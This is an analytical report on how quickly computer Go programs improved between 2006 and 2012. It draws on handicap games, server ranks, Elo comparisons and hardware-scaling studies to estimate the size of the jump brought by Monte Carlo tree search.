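| August 2012 | Crazy Stone | not given | Catalin Taranu 5p | 4 | won 1 of 2 |
| November 2012 | Zen | 30 cores | Yongil Ha 5p | 4 | won |

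Chaslot, Hoock and colleagues (2008) describe the 2008 wins by MoGo and Crazy Stone as the first by programs over professionals. MoGo beat Kim by only 1½ points. Afterwards Kim put its strength at "two or maybe three dan" and said he would have no chance giving nine stones, according to the American Go E-Journal (2008). But on the same day he easily won two fast games against MoGo, giving it nine and eleven stones, and lost a third giving it twelve. A reader of the American Go E-Journal pointed out that Kim had used about 11 minutes in the main game and MoGo about 50.

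MoGo ran on Huygens, a Dutch supercomputer. Wedd lists 800 nodes of four cores each, but the MoGo team told a mailing list that it had used 25 nodes with 800 cores in total. The team put the speed at nearly 15 teraflops (trillions of operations per second), more than a thousand times that of the chess computer Deep Blue. Crazy Stone ran on only an eight-core PC for its two wins over Aoba. With the second win, it became the first program to beat a professional with so small a handicap, according to remi-coulom.fr's *Crazy Stone Wins Second UEC Cup*. Between those two wins, MoGo lost three games in a row at seven stones, two to Kim and one to Chun-Hsun Chou, a Taiwanese player who had won a world championship the year before. Chou later said he had known by move 30 that he would win.

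In February 2009, MoGo played eight full-board games against three professionals in Taiwan and won two. One win was at a six-stone handicap, 17 months before Zen won at that handicap. Wedd noticed that whenever both sides won at least one game in these matches, the person had lost the first game and won the rest. He suggests that the players learned from the first game or from talking to each other, so a program's first game against a new opponent probably overstates its strength.

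The programs lost most of their other games that year. In August Kim beat Many Faces at a seven-stone handicap, and the 9-dan professional O Meien beat Zen. Later that month Chou beat three programs in two days. In November Zen played Aoba with a six-stone handicap, and the whole audience expected Zen to win until it lost a fight near the end. MoGo, with a three-stone handicap, lost to an amateur 7 dan in February and an amateur 5 dan in October. Fuego beat an amateur 6 dan in August with a four-stone handicap.

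**2010 and 2011.** Zen beat two 4-dan professionals with a six-stone handicap in 2010, but Erica and Fuego both lost with the same handicap that autumn, Erica to Rina Fujisawa, a 12-year-old professional 1 dan. In June 2011, four leading programs won only two of eight six-stone games in Taipei. Zen beat Hayashi with five stones in August and the 9-dan professional Meiko Tei with six in December.

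In 2012, Zen's games against Takemiya, one of the best-known players in Japan, attracted the most attention. Zen won by 11 points with a five-stone handicap and then by 20 points with four stones. Wedd's list gives the players three hours each, but *Zen Computer Go Program Beats Takemiya With Just 4 Stones* (American Go E-Journal, 2012) gives them 30 minutes each, followed by 60 seconds a move. Takemiya said, "I had no idea that computer go had come this far." The British Go Association quotes this remark and adds that it isn't clear how seriously professionals took these exhibition games.

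The games in the table are a selection. Counting every handicap game against a single professional in Wedd's list from 2008 to 2012 gives a fuller picture:

| Handicap | Years | Won by programs | Lost by programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 stones | 2008 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 stones | 2008 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 stones | 2008–2011 | 5 | 16 |
| 6 stones | 2009–2011 | 6 | 16 |
| 4 or 5 stones | 2011–2012 | 9 | 5 |

Programs won only about a quarter of their games at six and seven stones, so a first win at a new handicap was weak evidence of what they could do regularly. The last row looks different mainly because of Zen, which won seven of its eight games at four or five stones. Crazy Stone, Many Faces and Aya together won two of six. The opponents also ranged from a professional 1 dan to 9 dans, and organizers did not choose them to make results comparable from year to year.

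### Ranks on KGS

On KGS, programs played mostly against amateurs who had not prepared for them. Crazy Stone was 2 kyu in 2007 and Zen reached 1 dan in 2009, so a program must have first reached 1 kyu between those dates. In August 2010 a forum user, yoyoma (2010), announced in *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!* that Zen was the first program to hold 3 dan for at least 20 games, after being the first to hold 1 dan and 2 dan. Wedd's page on computer-go.info about a match that December dates the 3-dan rank to 2009. Both dates may be right, since Zen could have reached 3 dan for a few games in 2009 without keeping it.

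Zen played under several account names, with different computers and time limits:

| Date | Account | Rank | Time limit | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | Zen19 | 3 dan | fast games | not given |
| August 2010 | Zen19N | between 1 kyu and 1 dan | 30 minutes, then 30 seconds a move | not given |
| June 2011 | Zen19D | 5 dan | 15 seconds a move | six PCs, 26 cores |
| January 2012 | Zen19S | 5 dan | 20 minutes, then 30 seconds a move | four PCs |
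| March 2012 | Zen19N | 5 dan | slower than Zen19D | slower than Zen19D |
| March 2012 | Zen19D | 6 dan | 15 seconds a move | four PCs |

Fast games favoured the programs. In 2010 Zen's fast and slow accounts differed by two or three ranks, so some players doubted that it was really 3 dan. One, who had played several other programs, wrote that he played far worse at ten seconds a move because he had no time to look over the whole board. Another had watched Many Faces, then 1 dan, make moves that he thought a 15 kyu would avoid. A third answered that a program that wins half its games against 1 dans is a 1 dan, regardless of how its moves look. That is fair, but the rank applies only at the speed at which the program earned it.

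By 2011 the gap between fast and longer games had narrowed. In *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, yoyoma estimated that programs were typically about one stone weaker with 30 minutes and longer overtime. Zen's operator rated his program 5 dan in fast games and 4 dan in longer ones. Crazy Stone had reached 5 dan slightly earlier under another name but fell back to 4 dan within days.

Zen's slower account reached 5 dan about half a year after its fast account did. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012), a blog post on Zen's progress, lists the slower account at 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012, one rank below the fast account each year.

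Zen had won 62% of 58 rated games at 6 dan when yoyoma (2012) wrote about it in *Computers reach 6d on KGS*. Under KGS's ranking system, a correctly ranked player should win about half, so the rank was not too high for fast games. Another player in the thread objected that 15 seconds a move was the ideal speed for a program and that Zen had not really reached 6 dan.

### John Tromp's bet

In 1997 Darren Cook, a programmer, asked Go programmers and others when the first 1-dan program would appear. John Tromp, a Dutch computer scientist who was then 1 kyu, thought the answers were too optimistic. He offered to bet $1,000 that "I won't be beaten in a 10 game match before the year 2011", and Cook accepted.

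The bet tested something that KGS ranks did not. Tromp would play one program repeatedly, at a serious tournament pace, and could study its weaknesses beforehand. They eventually agreed on these terms, which computer-go.info records:

- The match would be the best of seven games, played from December 28 to 31, 2010, in the same building as the London Open Go Tournament.
- Each side had 90 minutes, and then had to play every 20 moves within five minutes.
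- Cook could choose a different program for each game.
- The original terms allowed any hardware that he could bring to the playing site. The two later agreed on a limit of about $5,000.
- In a final compromise, the first two games had to use a computer in the room, while the other five could use a remote one.

Tromp was a European 2 dan by then. Zen held 3 dan on KGS, but its author did not want it to take part, so Cook used Many Faces. In a poll of 36 people in *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010), a forum thread, 61% expected Tromp to win and 19% expected the computer to win.

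Tromp won the bet by winning the first four games in two days. A spectator in the thread was not impressed by the computer's play or the human's.

A year later, in January 2012, Zen played Tromp in a rerun of the challenge, a best-of-five match on KGS. Tromp played from New York and Zen from Japan, according to the American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012). Each side again had 90 minutes plus overtime. Zen ran on a single machine with two six-core processors, a far smaller computer than those MoGo had used.

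This time, forum members voted 24 to 15 in *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet* that the program would win. Zen won three games to one. A player reported in the same thread (2012) that Tromp resigned the third game after only 65 moves, which gave Zen a 2–1 lead.

Cook had used a weaker program in 2010, so the two matches do not measure a year's progress. The second match is better evidence about Zen than most exhibition games, because it was played without handicap stones and with long time limits, which favour people, and Tromp had an established European rank.

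### Games on the 9×9 board

On 9×9, programs won games against professionals earlier and without handicap stones. MoGo won one of three blitz games against Guo Juan, a 5-dan professional, at the Computer Olympiad in June 2007, though Black may have had the advantage of playing without komi. In March 2008 MoGo won one of three even games against Taranu in Paris. Its 256-core computer worked only during the game it won. *Supercomputer beats Go pro* (Audibert, Chaslot and colleagues, 2008), a poster by MoGo's developers, counts this as the first win over a professional on 9×9. The developers presumably excluded the 2007 game because it was blitz or because it may have been played without komi.

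Results over the next few months were mixed. Xiao Ai-Lin, a professional 1 dan, beat Leela in August 2008, and in September Crazy Stone beat O Meien, a professional 9 dan. Neither game had komi. Chou beat MoGo twice that month, but he wrote that he was shocked to find himself losing at move 11 of the first game and that he won it by setting a trap.

In February 2009 Chou, Shih Chin and Chien won seven of their eight even games against MoGo. Six months later Fuego beat Chou in one of two games. This was the first time a program had beaten a 9-dan professional in an even 9×9 game, according to the University of Alberta's *Some memorable games played by our Go program Fuego*. Single wins over 9 dans then became fairly common. MoGoTW, which shares some of MoGo's code, won one of three games against Chou in October 2009 and one of two in July 2010.

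Larger sets of games give a better idea of the gap. MoGoTW played 59 even games against professionals in three events in 2011 and won 17 of them, or 29%:

| Date | Professionals | Games | Won by MoGoTW |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | three, 1p to 9p | 8 | 1 |
| March 2011 | a group playing two or three games each | 21 | 7 |
| June 2011 | ten, 1p to 5p | 30 | 9 |

In some of the March games, White's komi was 8½ instead of the usual 7½, which helped MoGoTW because it always played White. In June, the same ten professionals also played it on a 7×7 board with a komi of 9½, and MoGoTW won all 20 games. In Paris in May, it won three of four 9×9 games against Chou and Ping-Chiang Chou, who were playing blindfold.

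Programs remained weaker than professionals on 9×9 in 2012, even as their handicaps on the full board shrank. Zen split two games with Hirofumi Ohashi, a 5-dan professional, on the day it beat Takemiya. In November, running on a faster cluster of four PCs with 30 cores in total, it played two games each against Ohashi and two other professionals, of 8 dan and 2 dan, and lost all six.

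## How large the jump was

In 2006 the best programs played at around 7 kyu on the full board. In March 2012 Zen held 6 dan in fast games on KGS, about 12 ranks higher. The evidence for the starting rank is thin, though, and other measures of the gain range from six stones to more than twenty.

Ranks are easier to subtract as numbers, with 1 dan as 1, 1 kyu as 0, 2 kyu as −1 and so on down.

### Handicap games

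Wedd's rules on computer-go.info give each handicap game a break-even rank, the rank at which the program would win half the time. Myungwan Kim, the 8-dan professional who lost to MoGo in August 2008, counts as amateur 8⅔ dan, and the nine stones he gave MoGo count as 8½ ranks. Subtracting the handicap from Kim's rank gives MoGo a break-even rank of 0.17, or about 1 kyu.

The table applies the same arithmetic to some of the best-known wins.

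| Date | Program | Opponent, as an amateur dan rank | Handicap | Break-even rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1997 | HandTalk | 6 | 11 stones | −4.5 (5 to 6 kyu) |
| August 2008 | MoGo | 8.7 | 9 | 0.2 (1 kyu) |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | 7.3 | 7 | 0.8 (1 dan) |
| February 2009 | MoGo | 9 | 7 | 2.5 (2 to 3 dan) |
| July 2010 | Zen | 7.3 | 6 | 1.8 (2 dan) |
| August 2011 | Zen | 8 | 5 | 3.5 (3 to 4 dan) |
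| March 2012 | Zen | 9 | 4 | 5.5 (5 to 6 dan) |

Programs gained 4.7 ranks in the 10¾ years between HandTalk's match and MoGo's win over Kim, or about 0.4 a year. They gained 5.3 ranks in the next 3½ years, up to Zen's win over Takemiya, or about 1.5 a year. By this measure progress more than tripled in speed, but the change could have come at any time between 1997 and 2008, because there are almost no useful games from those years.

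The choice of conversion between professional and amateur ranks matters little here. Rimmel and colleagues treat a professional 1 dan as nearly equal to an amateur 7 dan, while Wedd equates it with 6⅓ dan. Using Rimmel's figure would raise every result against a professional by two thirds of a stone and leave HandTalk's unchanged, so the rate of improvement before August 2008 would be 0.5 stones a year instead of 0.4.

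A single win gives only a rough lower bound on a program's strength, since a program a full rank too weak still wins about a quarter of its games. Famous wins are also a biased sample, because the more often programs try a new handicap, the sooner one wins by luck.

MoGo beat Chun-Hsun Chou with seven stones in February 2009, which, taken alone, gives a break-even rank of 2½ dan. But according to the list of matches on computer-go.info, Chou played ten seven-stone games against leading programs between September 2008 and July 2010 and lost only that one. The programs' 10% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 380 Elo, or two ranks at this level by the European figures, so they were between 1 kyu and 1 dan. Rimmel and colleagues, who watched Chou beat three programs in August 2009, judged that winning with seven stones against a top player was "still almost impossible".

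Zen's wins in 2011 and 2012, by contrast, probably overstate its strength. It won seven of its eight games at four or five stones, where its average break-even rank was about 4½ dan. Its 88% win rate adds 340 Elo, or 1½ ranks, which would make Zen about 6 dan. That could easily be a rank too high, because there were only eight games, and some were exhibitions that the professionals may not have taken seriously.

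With losses counted, programs rose from about 1 kyu or 1 dan in 2009 to about 6 dan in 2012. They gained roughly five stones between HandTalk's match and 2009, and five or six more by 2012.

### KGS ranks and the question of a break

Grace measured progress using the KGS ranks of programs that had held a rank for at least 20 games in a row, and found a gain of about one stone a year between 2007 and 2012. Zen's ranks rose by close to one dan a year. The gain of one stone a year is about the same as her average for the previous three decades, so her figures show no obvious change of pace in Go. In all six fields she surveyed, including chess, factoring and machine learning, she found that improvements tended to be incremental and fairly smooth on the scale of years.

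Gelly and Silver wrote that Monte Carlo search had "revolutionised the performance of computer Go programs". Enzenberger and Müller (2009) claimed in *Fuego* that computer Go had made "more progress within 3 years than in the two decades before".

Go programs gained 17 stones in 20 years, or 0.8 a year, but the gains were uneven. Goliath's win in November 1991 gives a break-even rank of −11.5 (12 or 13 kyu), and Zen's win in March 2012 gives 5.5. A straight line between these two points is between 1 and 2 kyu in late 2004, when GNU Go's developers put the best programs at 6 to 8 kyu. Programs had fallen four to six stones behind the line by then, and they made up the whole distance by 2012.

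Most of the catching up came before Grace's best data begin. Her list of programs starts in 2007, and Zen's ranks start in 2009. GNU Go still won the full-board Olympiad in May 2006, but in 2007 Crazy Stone was 2 kyu on KGS. If the best programs of 2006 were 6 to 8 kyu, the leader's rank rose four to six stones in about a year and a half. It rose only two more stones, to 1 dan, by 2009, and another five by March 2012.

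| Period | Leading program's rank | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2007 | 6–8 kyu to 2 kyu | 4 to 6 stones |
| 2007 to 2009 | 2 kyu to 1 dan | 2 stones |
| 2009 to March 2012 | 1 dan to 6 dan | 5 stones |

The first row is the least certain. The rank of 6 to 8 kyu is based on results from several Go servers and an estimate of how far the commercial programs were ahead of GNU Go, while Crazy Stone's rank comes from KGS alone. The improvement reached other programs later, and GNU Go still finished ahead of Many Faces and Leela in August 2008.

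Measured in stones, Enzenberger and Müller's claim is wrong. Programs gained about seven ranks in the three years after 2006, from 7 kyu to 1 dan. At the average rate between 1978 and 2004, about 0.6 ranks a year, they gained 11 or 12 in the two decades before 2006.

It is nearly right when measured in Elo, because a rank is worth more points at higher levels. Interpolating between the European figures of 87 points per rank at 20 kyu and 174 at 1 dan gives about 1,350 points for the two decades and about 1,100 for the three years. This illustrates Grace's warning that progress which is slowing down by one measure is always speeding up by another.

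Grace found that chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Go programs gained about 70 a year in the two decades before 2006, and about 370 a year after that. Even before 2006, then, Go programs were improving at least as fast as chess programs had, but they had much further to go because they had started as beginners.

Grace (2020) estimated in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level, which they had passed by 1987, to the level of the best humans in 2017. This is 38 ranks on Wedd's scale, from 30 kyu to 9 dan, or at most about 1.3 a year. The gain of 12 ranks between 2006 and 2012 was faster than this average, but less than twice as fast. However, the page relies on her 2013 chart for the early years and repeats the warning that those ranks were informed guesses.

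### GNU Go as a fixed opponent

GNU Go changed little after 2004, so the gap in strength between it and the leading programs is another measure of the gain. By one unsourced estimate, it was six or seven stones weaker than the best commercial programs on good hardware in early 2009.

Enzenberger and Müller report that their program Fuego, running on eight cores, had a rating of 2290 on the 19×19 version of CGOS in January 2009, the second highest any program had reached there. GNU Go's rating on CGOS is fixed at 1800, so Fuego was 490 points ahead and should have won about 94% of games between them. On KGS, Fuego was 2 kyu.

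Converting Elo points to stones requires ratings and ranks for the same programs. The best set is in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, the program with which DeepMind first beat a professional in even games. The paper reports a tournament between AlphaGo and five older programs, with about five seconds per move and each program running on the best hardware it could use. The KGS ranks in the table are the highest each program had reached online, sometimes with a different version from the one in the tournament.

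| Program | Processors | KGS rank | Elo | Elo above GNU Go | KGS ranks above GNU Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Go 3.8 | 1 | 5 kyu | 431 | | |
| Fuego | 16 | not given | 1148 | 717 | |
| Pachi | 16 | 2 dan | 1298 | 867 | 6 |
| Zen 5 | 8 | 6 dan | 1888 | 1457 | 10 |
| Crazy Stone 2015 | 32 | 6 dan | 1929 | 1498 | 10 |

Silver and colleagues equate one KGS rank with roughly 230 Elo, a gap at which the stronger player wins 79% of games. By that measure, Crazy Stone would be only 6½ ranks stronger than GNU Go, but their KGS ranks differ by ten, which implies about 150 points per rank. Pachi's figures also give about 150 points per rank, since it is 6 ranks and 867 points above GNU Go, and 4 ranks and about 600 points below the two strongest programs.

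The same tournament gives a second estimate of a stone's value. Crazy Stone, Zen and Pachi also played with four handicap stones. White kept the usual komi of 7½ points, so the handicap was equivalent to three free moves. It added 597 Elo to Crazy Stone's rating, 525 to Zen's and 458 to Pachi's, or about 199, 175 and 153 per free move. A stone was again worth more to a stronger program. GNU Go was much weaker than Pachi, so a stone was probably worth less than 153 points at its level, and the 1,498-point gap between GNU Go and Crazy Stone amounts to roughly ten stones.

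GNU Go's rating is the weak point in this calculation. Silver and colleagues list its win rates only against versions of AlphaGo, and it lost almost every game. One version, rated 1457 and using no neural networks, won 99% of its games against GNU Go, with a 95% confidence interval of 97% to 100%. That interval is consistent with any rating gap above about 600 points, while the two ratings are 1,026 points apart. If GNU Go's true rating were 200 points higher, the gap between it and Crazy Stone would shrink by more than one stone.

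Another problem is that these are 2015 versions on 2015 hardware. But Zen had already reached 6 dan on KGS in March 2012, so the gap in ranks would have been much the same then.

In January 2009, Fuego led GNU Go by 490 points, or about three stones at 150 points per stone. Their KGS ranks, 2 kyu and 5 kyu, were also three apart. Zen was 1 dan on KGS in 2009 and soon 2 dan, which would put it five or six stones above GNU Go. The unsourced estimate of six or seven stones is therefore a little high but not unreasonable.

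By 2013, programs using Monte Carlo tree search needed very little search to beat GNU Go. *How strong MCTS bots work these days* (Hyperpape, 2013), a Go forum post relaying results from a programmers' mailing list, reported that Aya could do it with 350 playouts per move and Oakfoam with 700. Aya reached 1 kyu on KGS with 1,200 playouts and 1 dan with 2,500. In 2007, Crazy Stone could run about 57,000 playouts per move in its 32-minute games against GNU Go and won only 37.5% of them. Aya did better with less than a hundredth as many playouts, though each one contained more Go knowledge and probably took longer to run.

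### Many Faces of Go with and without tree search

David Fotland added Monte Carlo tree search to a program that was more than twenty years old, so his figures come close to a before-and-after test. According to *The Many Faces of Go, Version 12*, a page on his Smart Games website, combining the new search with the knowledge in version 11 immediately gained "over five stones". Later improvements brought the total to more than seven.

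The ranks on the same page are consistent with these figures. Version 11 had a 6-kyu diploma from the Nihon Ki-in, the Japanese professional association, and was 8 kyu on the NNGS server. Version 12 was stronger than 1 dan on KGS, based on hundreds of games, a gain of six to eight ranks. According to Mike Novack, who answered a buyer's question in *Strength of MFoG Ver12 Registered?*, version 12 was about 2 kyu at release and reached 1 dan on a good home computer only after updates. The first release would then have been four to six ranks above version 11, which also fits "over five stones".

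Smart Games was selling the program, and the ranks come from three different organisations. A more serious problem is that version 11 dates from 2002 or earlier. By October 2005 Fotland had a newer version that he judged about two stones stronger. If he measured the gains of five and seven stones from version 11, the gain over his best program before tree search was closer to three stones at first and five later.

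### Players who knew the program's weaknesses

All these measures come from games against opponents who had not studied the program for long. The old programs played far below their ranks against people who had studied them, and Wedd collected the most striking cases on computer-go.info.

- In August 1998 Martin Müller, whom Wedd lists as 5 dan, beat Many Faces after giving it 29 stones.
- In July 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a 5 kyu, beat HandTalk after giving it 17 stones.
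- In February 1998 Gailly beat Go++ after giving it 20 stones.

HandTalk beat two inseis with an 11-stone handicap eight months before it lost to Gailly. Its break-even rank was between 5 and 6 kyu in that match and between 21 and 22 kyu, 16 stones lower, in the game with Gailly, who was himself no stronger than 5 to 6 kyu. The same rules give both Many Faces and Go++ a break-even rank of 24 or 25 kyu.

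These figures are approximate because Wedd's rule that each stone is worth one rank is least reliable at such large handicaps. He also reports the handicap Gailly gave HandTalk inconsistently, as 20 stones in his introduction and 17 in his table. Gailly played the commercial version, which may have been weaker than the one that won the prize. Wedd thinks it mattered more that Gailly had spent many games looking for weaknesses. He thinks a person can improve his results against a program by nine stones or more by playing it repeatedly.

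Not every informed opponent did so well. After Many Faces won its exhibition game at Gifu in 2005, a correspondent reminded Fotland of a review on the British Go Association's website, in which a 1 kyu wrote that he could beat version 11 while giving it nine stones. That would put the program no higher than 9 or 10 kyu, two to four ranks below its official ranks. Fotland thought it was as good as a 1 kyu at the endgame, at standard corner sequences and at judging which groups live, but much weaker in the opening and early middle game. An opponent who knows this can try to win in those stages.

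Wedd considers his warning less relevant from 2008 on. Monte Carlo programs choose their moves partly at random, so a player can't be sure that a program will repeat a blunder in the same position. He thinks it is still possible to learn to exploit these programs, but harder.

In Taiwan in February 2009, there were five matches in which MoGo and its human opponent each won at least one game. In all five, the person lost the first game and won the rest, which appears to support the idea that people could still learn. Four of these matches ended 1–1 and one ended 3–1, so the chance of this pattern if the results came in random order was (1/2)⁴ × 1/4, or 1 in 64. Wedd noticed the pattern after the games, so it is weaker evidence than if he had predicted it.

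Other matches on the 9×9 board had mixed results. In June 2011 Kim Young Sam, a professional 8 dan, lost two games to the program MyGoFriend and then won the next two. But when Fan Hui, a professional 2 dan, played MoGo in August 2009, he repeated the previous game up to move 13, tried to improve on his own play, and lost.

Even if the players in Taiwan learned, the effect was probably small compared with Gailly's. A player who goes from winning half his games to winning 90% has gained about 380 Elo, or two stones at dan level. The players who faced MoGo on the full board did not raise the handicap after they began to win, so nobody tested whether they could have given MoGo ten more stones.

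John Tromp's 4–0 win over Many Faces in 2010 is a better test, because he knew for years that he would have to play a program. If Many Faces was about 1 dan, a European 2 dan like Tromp would have had a 73% chance of winning each game without special preparation, and a 29% chance of winning all four. His win is therefore plausible even if Many Faces had no hidden weakness worth a stone or more. He lost 3–1 to Zen a year later.

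If preparation was worth about two stones against the programs of 2009, it would bring a 1 dan program down to 2 kyu. Against prepared opponents, programs would then have risen from between 21 and 25 kyu in 1998 to 2 kyu in 2009, a gain of 20 stones or more. This is an upper limit, because some of the gain may have come before 2006 and there is no record of anyone studying a Monte Carlo program in those years as persistently as Gailly studied HandTalk. Still, the old programs' ranks overstated their strength against a determined opponent by more than the new programs' ranks did, so the true gain was probably larger than the ranks imply.

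### The gain in stones and in years of earlier progress

The table leaves out games against prepared opponents. The first row starts from HandTalk's rank in 1997 because there are no good handicap games from just before 2006.

| Measure | Gain by 2009 | Gain by 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Handicap games, with losses counted | 5 stones | 10 to 11 stones |
| Ranks on Go servers | 6 to 8 | 10 to 13 |
| Ratings and ranks relative to GNU Go | 3 to 6 | 6½ to 10 |
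| Many Faces before and after tree search | 3 to 7 | not measured |

Reasonable central estimates of the improvement are five to seven stones by 2009 and ten to twelve by 2012. The lowest figure in the last column, 6½, comes from converting Elo to ranks at 230 Elo per rank, which doesn't match the same programs' KGS ranks. The highest depends on a starting rank of 8 kyu and a final rank from fast games.

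How surprising this was depends on how fast programs had been improving before. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts developed a way to express such jumps in years. The method divides the gain by the earlier yearly rate and subtracts the time that passed. If a quantity had been growing by 2 units a year and then grew by 200 in five years, it made 100 years of progress at the old rate and arrived 95 years early. The investigation covered ships, bridges, chess programs and other technologies, but not Go.

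The next table applies this method to the central estimates, spreading the gain by 2009 over three years and the gain by 2012 over six. It uses three earlier rates of progress. One stone a year is Grace's long-run average, 0.6 is the average between 1978 and 2004, and 0.2 represents the view that progress had nearly stopped.

| Earlier rate, in stones a year | Years of progress gained by 2009 | Years early | Years of progress gained by 2012 | Years early |
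|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 7 | 2 to 4 | 10 to 12 | 4 to 6 |
| 0.6 | 8 to 12 | 5 to 9 | 17 to 20 | 11 to 14 |
| 0.2 | 25 to 35 | 22 to 32 | 50 to 60 | 44 to 54 |

The closer the assumed earlier rate of progress is to zero, the more years of progress the jump equals, without limit. The case for a near-zero rate rests on HandTalk's 1997 rank, which was probably too high. One stone a year is too fast for the years just before 2006. The middle row is the best supported, and it implies that programs made roughly ten years of progress in three.

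AI Impacts calls a jump a moderate discontinuity if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress, and a large one if it equals more. It found no jump of more than ten years in chess between 1984 and 2018. If Go programs had previously improved by 0.6 stones a year, their gain by 2009 falls just short of the ten-year threshold. Their gain by 2012 passes it, but came from six years of separate improvements to several programs, and AI Impacts requires the progress to happen on a single occasion. It also calls a discontinuity robust only when the earlier trend is clear enough to extrapolate. For Go, an error of two ranks in the starting point would change the middle estimate for 2009 by more than three years.

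## How much came from hardware and how much from people

Computers became faster between 2006 and 2012, and by 2011 the leading Go programs ran on dozens of processor cores. Some of the ten to twelve stones gained over the period must therefore have come from hardware. That share is hard to isolate because the programs of 2006, unlike those of 2012, would have gained little from a faster computer.

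### Extra time for GNU Go and for MoGo

Raising GNU Go's level makes it spend longer on its moves. McIntyre (2008), in *Is Rémi correct?*, forwarded an exchange from the computer-go mailing list about whether higher levels made it stronger. Weston Markham had found that GNU Go played best at level 8, a little worse at level 9 and worse again at level 10. Above level 10 it played better, but took dramatically more time. Don Dailey, who set up CGOS, also found GNU Go no weaker at level 8 than at level 10.

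A Monte Carlo program uses extra time to run more playouts. Dailey's 2008 study measured how much the extra playouts improved play on the 9×9 board, using MoGo and a much weaker Monte Carlo program called FatMan. According to Grace, the lowest version of MoGo ran 64 playouts per move and the lowest version of FatMan ran 1,024, which made them about equally strong. Each higher version ran twice as many playouts as the one below it.

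Coulom suspected that games between similar programs distorted the ratings. To check, Dailey had each version of MoGo play 500 games against GNU Go alone. He fixed GNU Go's rating at 1800 in both cases.

| MoGo's playouts per move | Wins against GNU Go | Rating from games against GNU Go only | Rating in the full study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1% | 1004 | 688 |
| 128 | 5% | 1281 | 1093 |
| 256 | 18% | 1534 | 1331 |
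| 512 | 37% | 1711 | 1554 |
| 1,024 | 52% | 1814 | 1751 |
| 2,048 | 72% | 1961 | 1971 |
| 4,096 | 78% | 2016 | 2058 |
| 8,192 | 87% | 2124 | 2270 |
| 16,384 | 92% | 2234 | 2347 |
| 32,768 | 95% | 2319 | 2470 |

In the full study, MoGo gained an average of about 255 Elo from each of the first five doublings and about 125 from each of the last four. Against GNU Go alone, the averages were about 190 and 90. Coulom was right that the opponents matter, but the size of the effect is uncertain because GNU Go played at level 8 in the full study and level 10 in the second test, and a win rate near 95% gives only a rough rating.

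### Doubling the playouts on the full board

The MoGo team had its program play against itself with twice as many playouts on one side. *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues, 2010) reports the win rates, and the Elo figures are calculated from them.

| Playouts per move, weaker side | 9×9: wins with twice as many | Elo | 19×19: wins with twice as many | Elo |
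|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.1% | 156 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 4,000 | 68.7% | 137 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 16,000 | 66.5% | 119 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 256,000 | 61.0% | 78 | 58.5% | 60 |

The gain shrinks on both boards, falling from 392 Elo to 60 on 19×19. The figures for small numbers of playouts also overstate the gain against other opponents, because a program that searches slightly deeper than an otherwise identical one finds exactly what the other misses.

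Petr Baudiš, the author of Pachi, and Jean-loup Gailly avoided this problem in *PACHI* (2012) by testing Pachi against a different program, Fuego, on 19×19. Fuego always ran 550,000 playouts per move. They varied Pachi's playouts from about 15,600 to 8 million per move and generally played 5,000 games for each setting. Pachi was about three stones stronger than Fuego when both used the same time, so Fuego received up to 50.5 points of komi to keep the games close.

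Each doubling gained Pachi about 100 Elo near the middle of this range, where the two programs used equal time. At the top of the range it still gained about 50, with no sign of a plateau. Baudiš and Gailly could not test further because each game already took more than nine hours. They also found that self-play exaggerates gains. Going from one core to two gained Pachi 380 Elo against itself and 150 against Fuego.

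Richard Segal, who ran a version of Fuego on an IBM supercomputer, was more pessimistic. He played 1,000 games of Fuego against itself for each doubling of thinking time on a single core. The gains shrank, and the curve he fitted to them levelled off at a strength he judged well below expert play. On the mailing list, Nick Wedd (2011) replied that shrinking gains need not lead to a limit, since log(log N) also grows ever more slowly but never stops. Don Dailey (2011) noted that Segal's ceiling was 4,154 Elo above Fuego at one minute per game. At 100 Elo per rank that would be 41 ranks, far above any human. Dailey's conversion gives too many ranks, since Segal's figures come from self-play and a dan rank is worth more than 100 Elo. Even so, a ceiling that far above Fuego makes Segal's curve poor evidence of a low limit.

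### What is lost when processors work at once

Much of the extra computing power after 2006 came from adding processors, but eight cores do not necessarily do as much work as one core that is eight times faster.

One difficulty with using more cores is that they have to share the tree. If a program locks the whole tree whenever one core updates it, the others have to wait. Coulom measured this effect with Crazy Stone, and his results are quoted in *Go questions*, a thread on a chess programming forum. With one lock for the tree, four cores ran 2.7 times as many playouts per second as one core, and eight cores ran only 2.6 times as many. Without locks, eight cores ran 6.5 times as many. In *A Lock-free Multithreaded Monte-Carlo Tree Search Algorithm*, Enzenberger and Müller removed the locks from Fuego and accepted that a few counts would occasionally be wrong.

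The other reason is that a playout can't use the results of playouts still in progress. If eight cores start together, they all read the same counts and follow the same path through the tree. Programs therefore add a "virtual loss" to each position a core passes through and remove it when the playout ends. Until then the path looks worse, so the other cores try different ones. In Segal's simulations of an ideal machine, Fuego's search scaled almost perfectly to 64 threads with virtual losses, but only to eight without them.

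These methods worked very well within one computer. Pachi on 22 cores was as strong as Pachi on one core with 21.7 (±0.5) times as much thinking time. Coulom told Laskos, in *Go questions*, that Crazy Stone's speed grew almost in proportion to the number of cores, up to 24.

Clusters did worse because each machine grows its own tree, and the network is too slow to share every result. MoGo's machines average their counts about three times a second, and only for positions near the root that have received at least 5% of the playouts. Bourki and colleagues compared a version of this with machines that vote on the move only at the end. With 40 machines on 19×19, the version that shared counts won 94% of the games.

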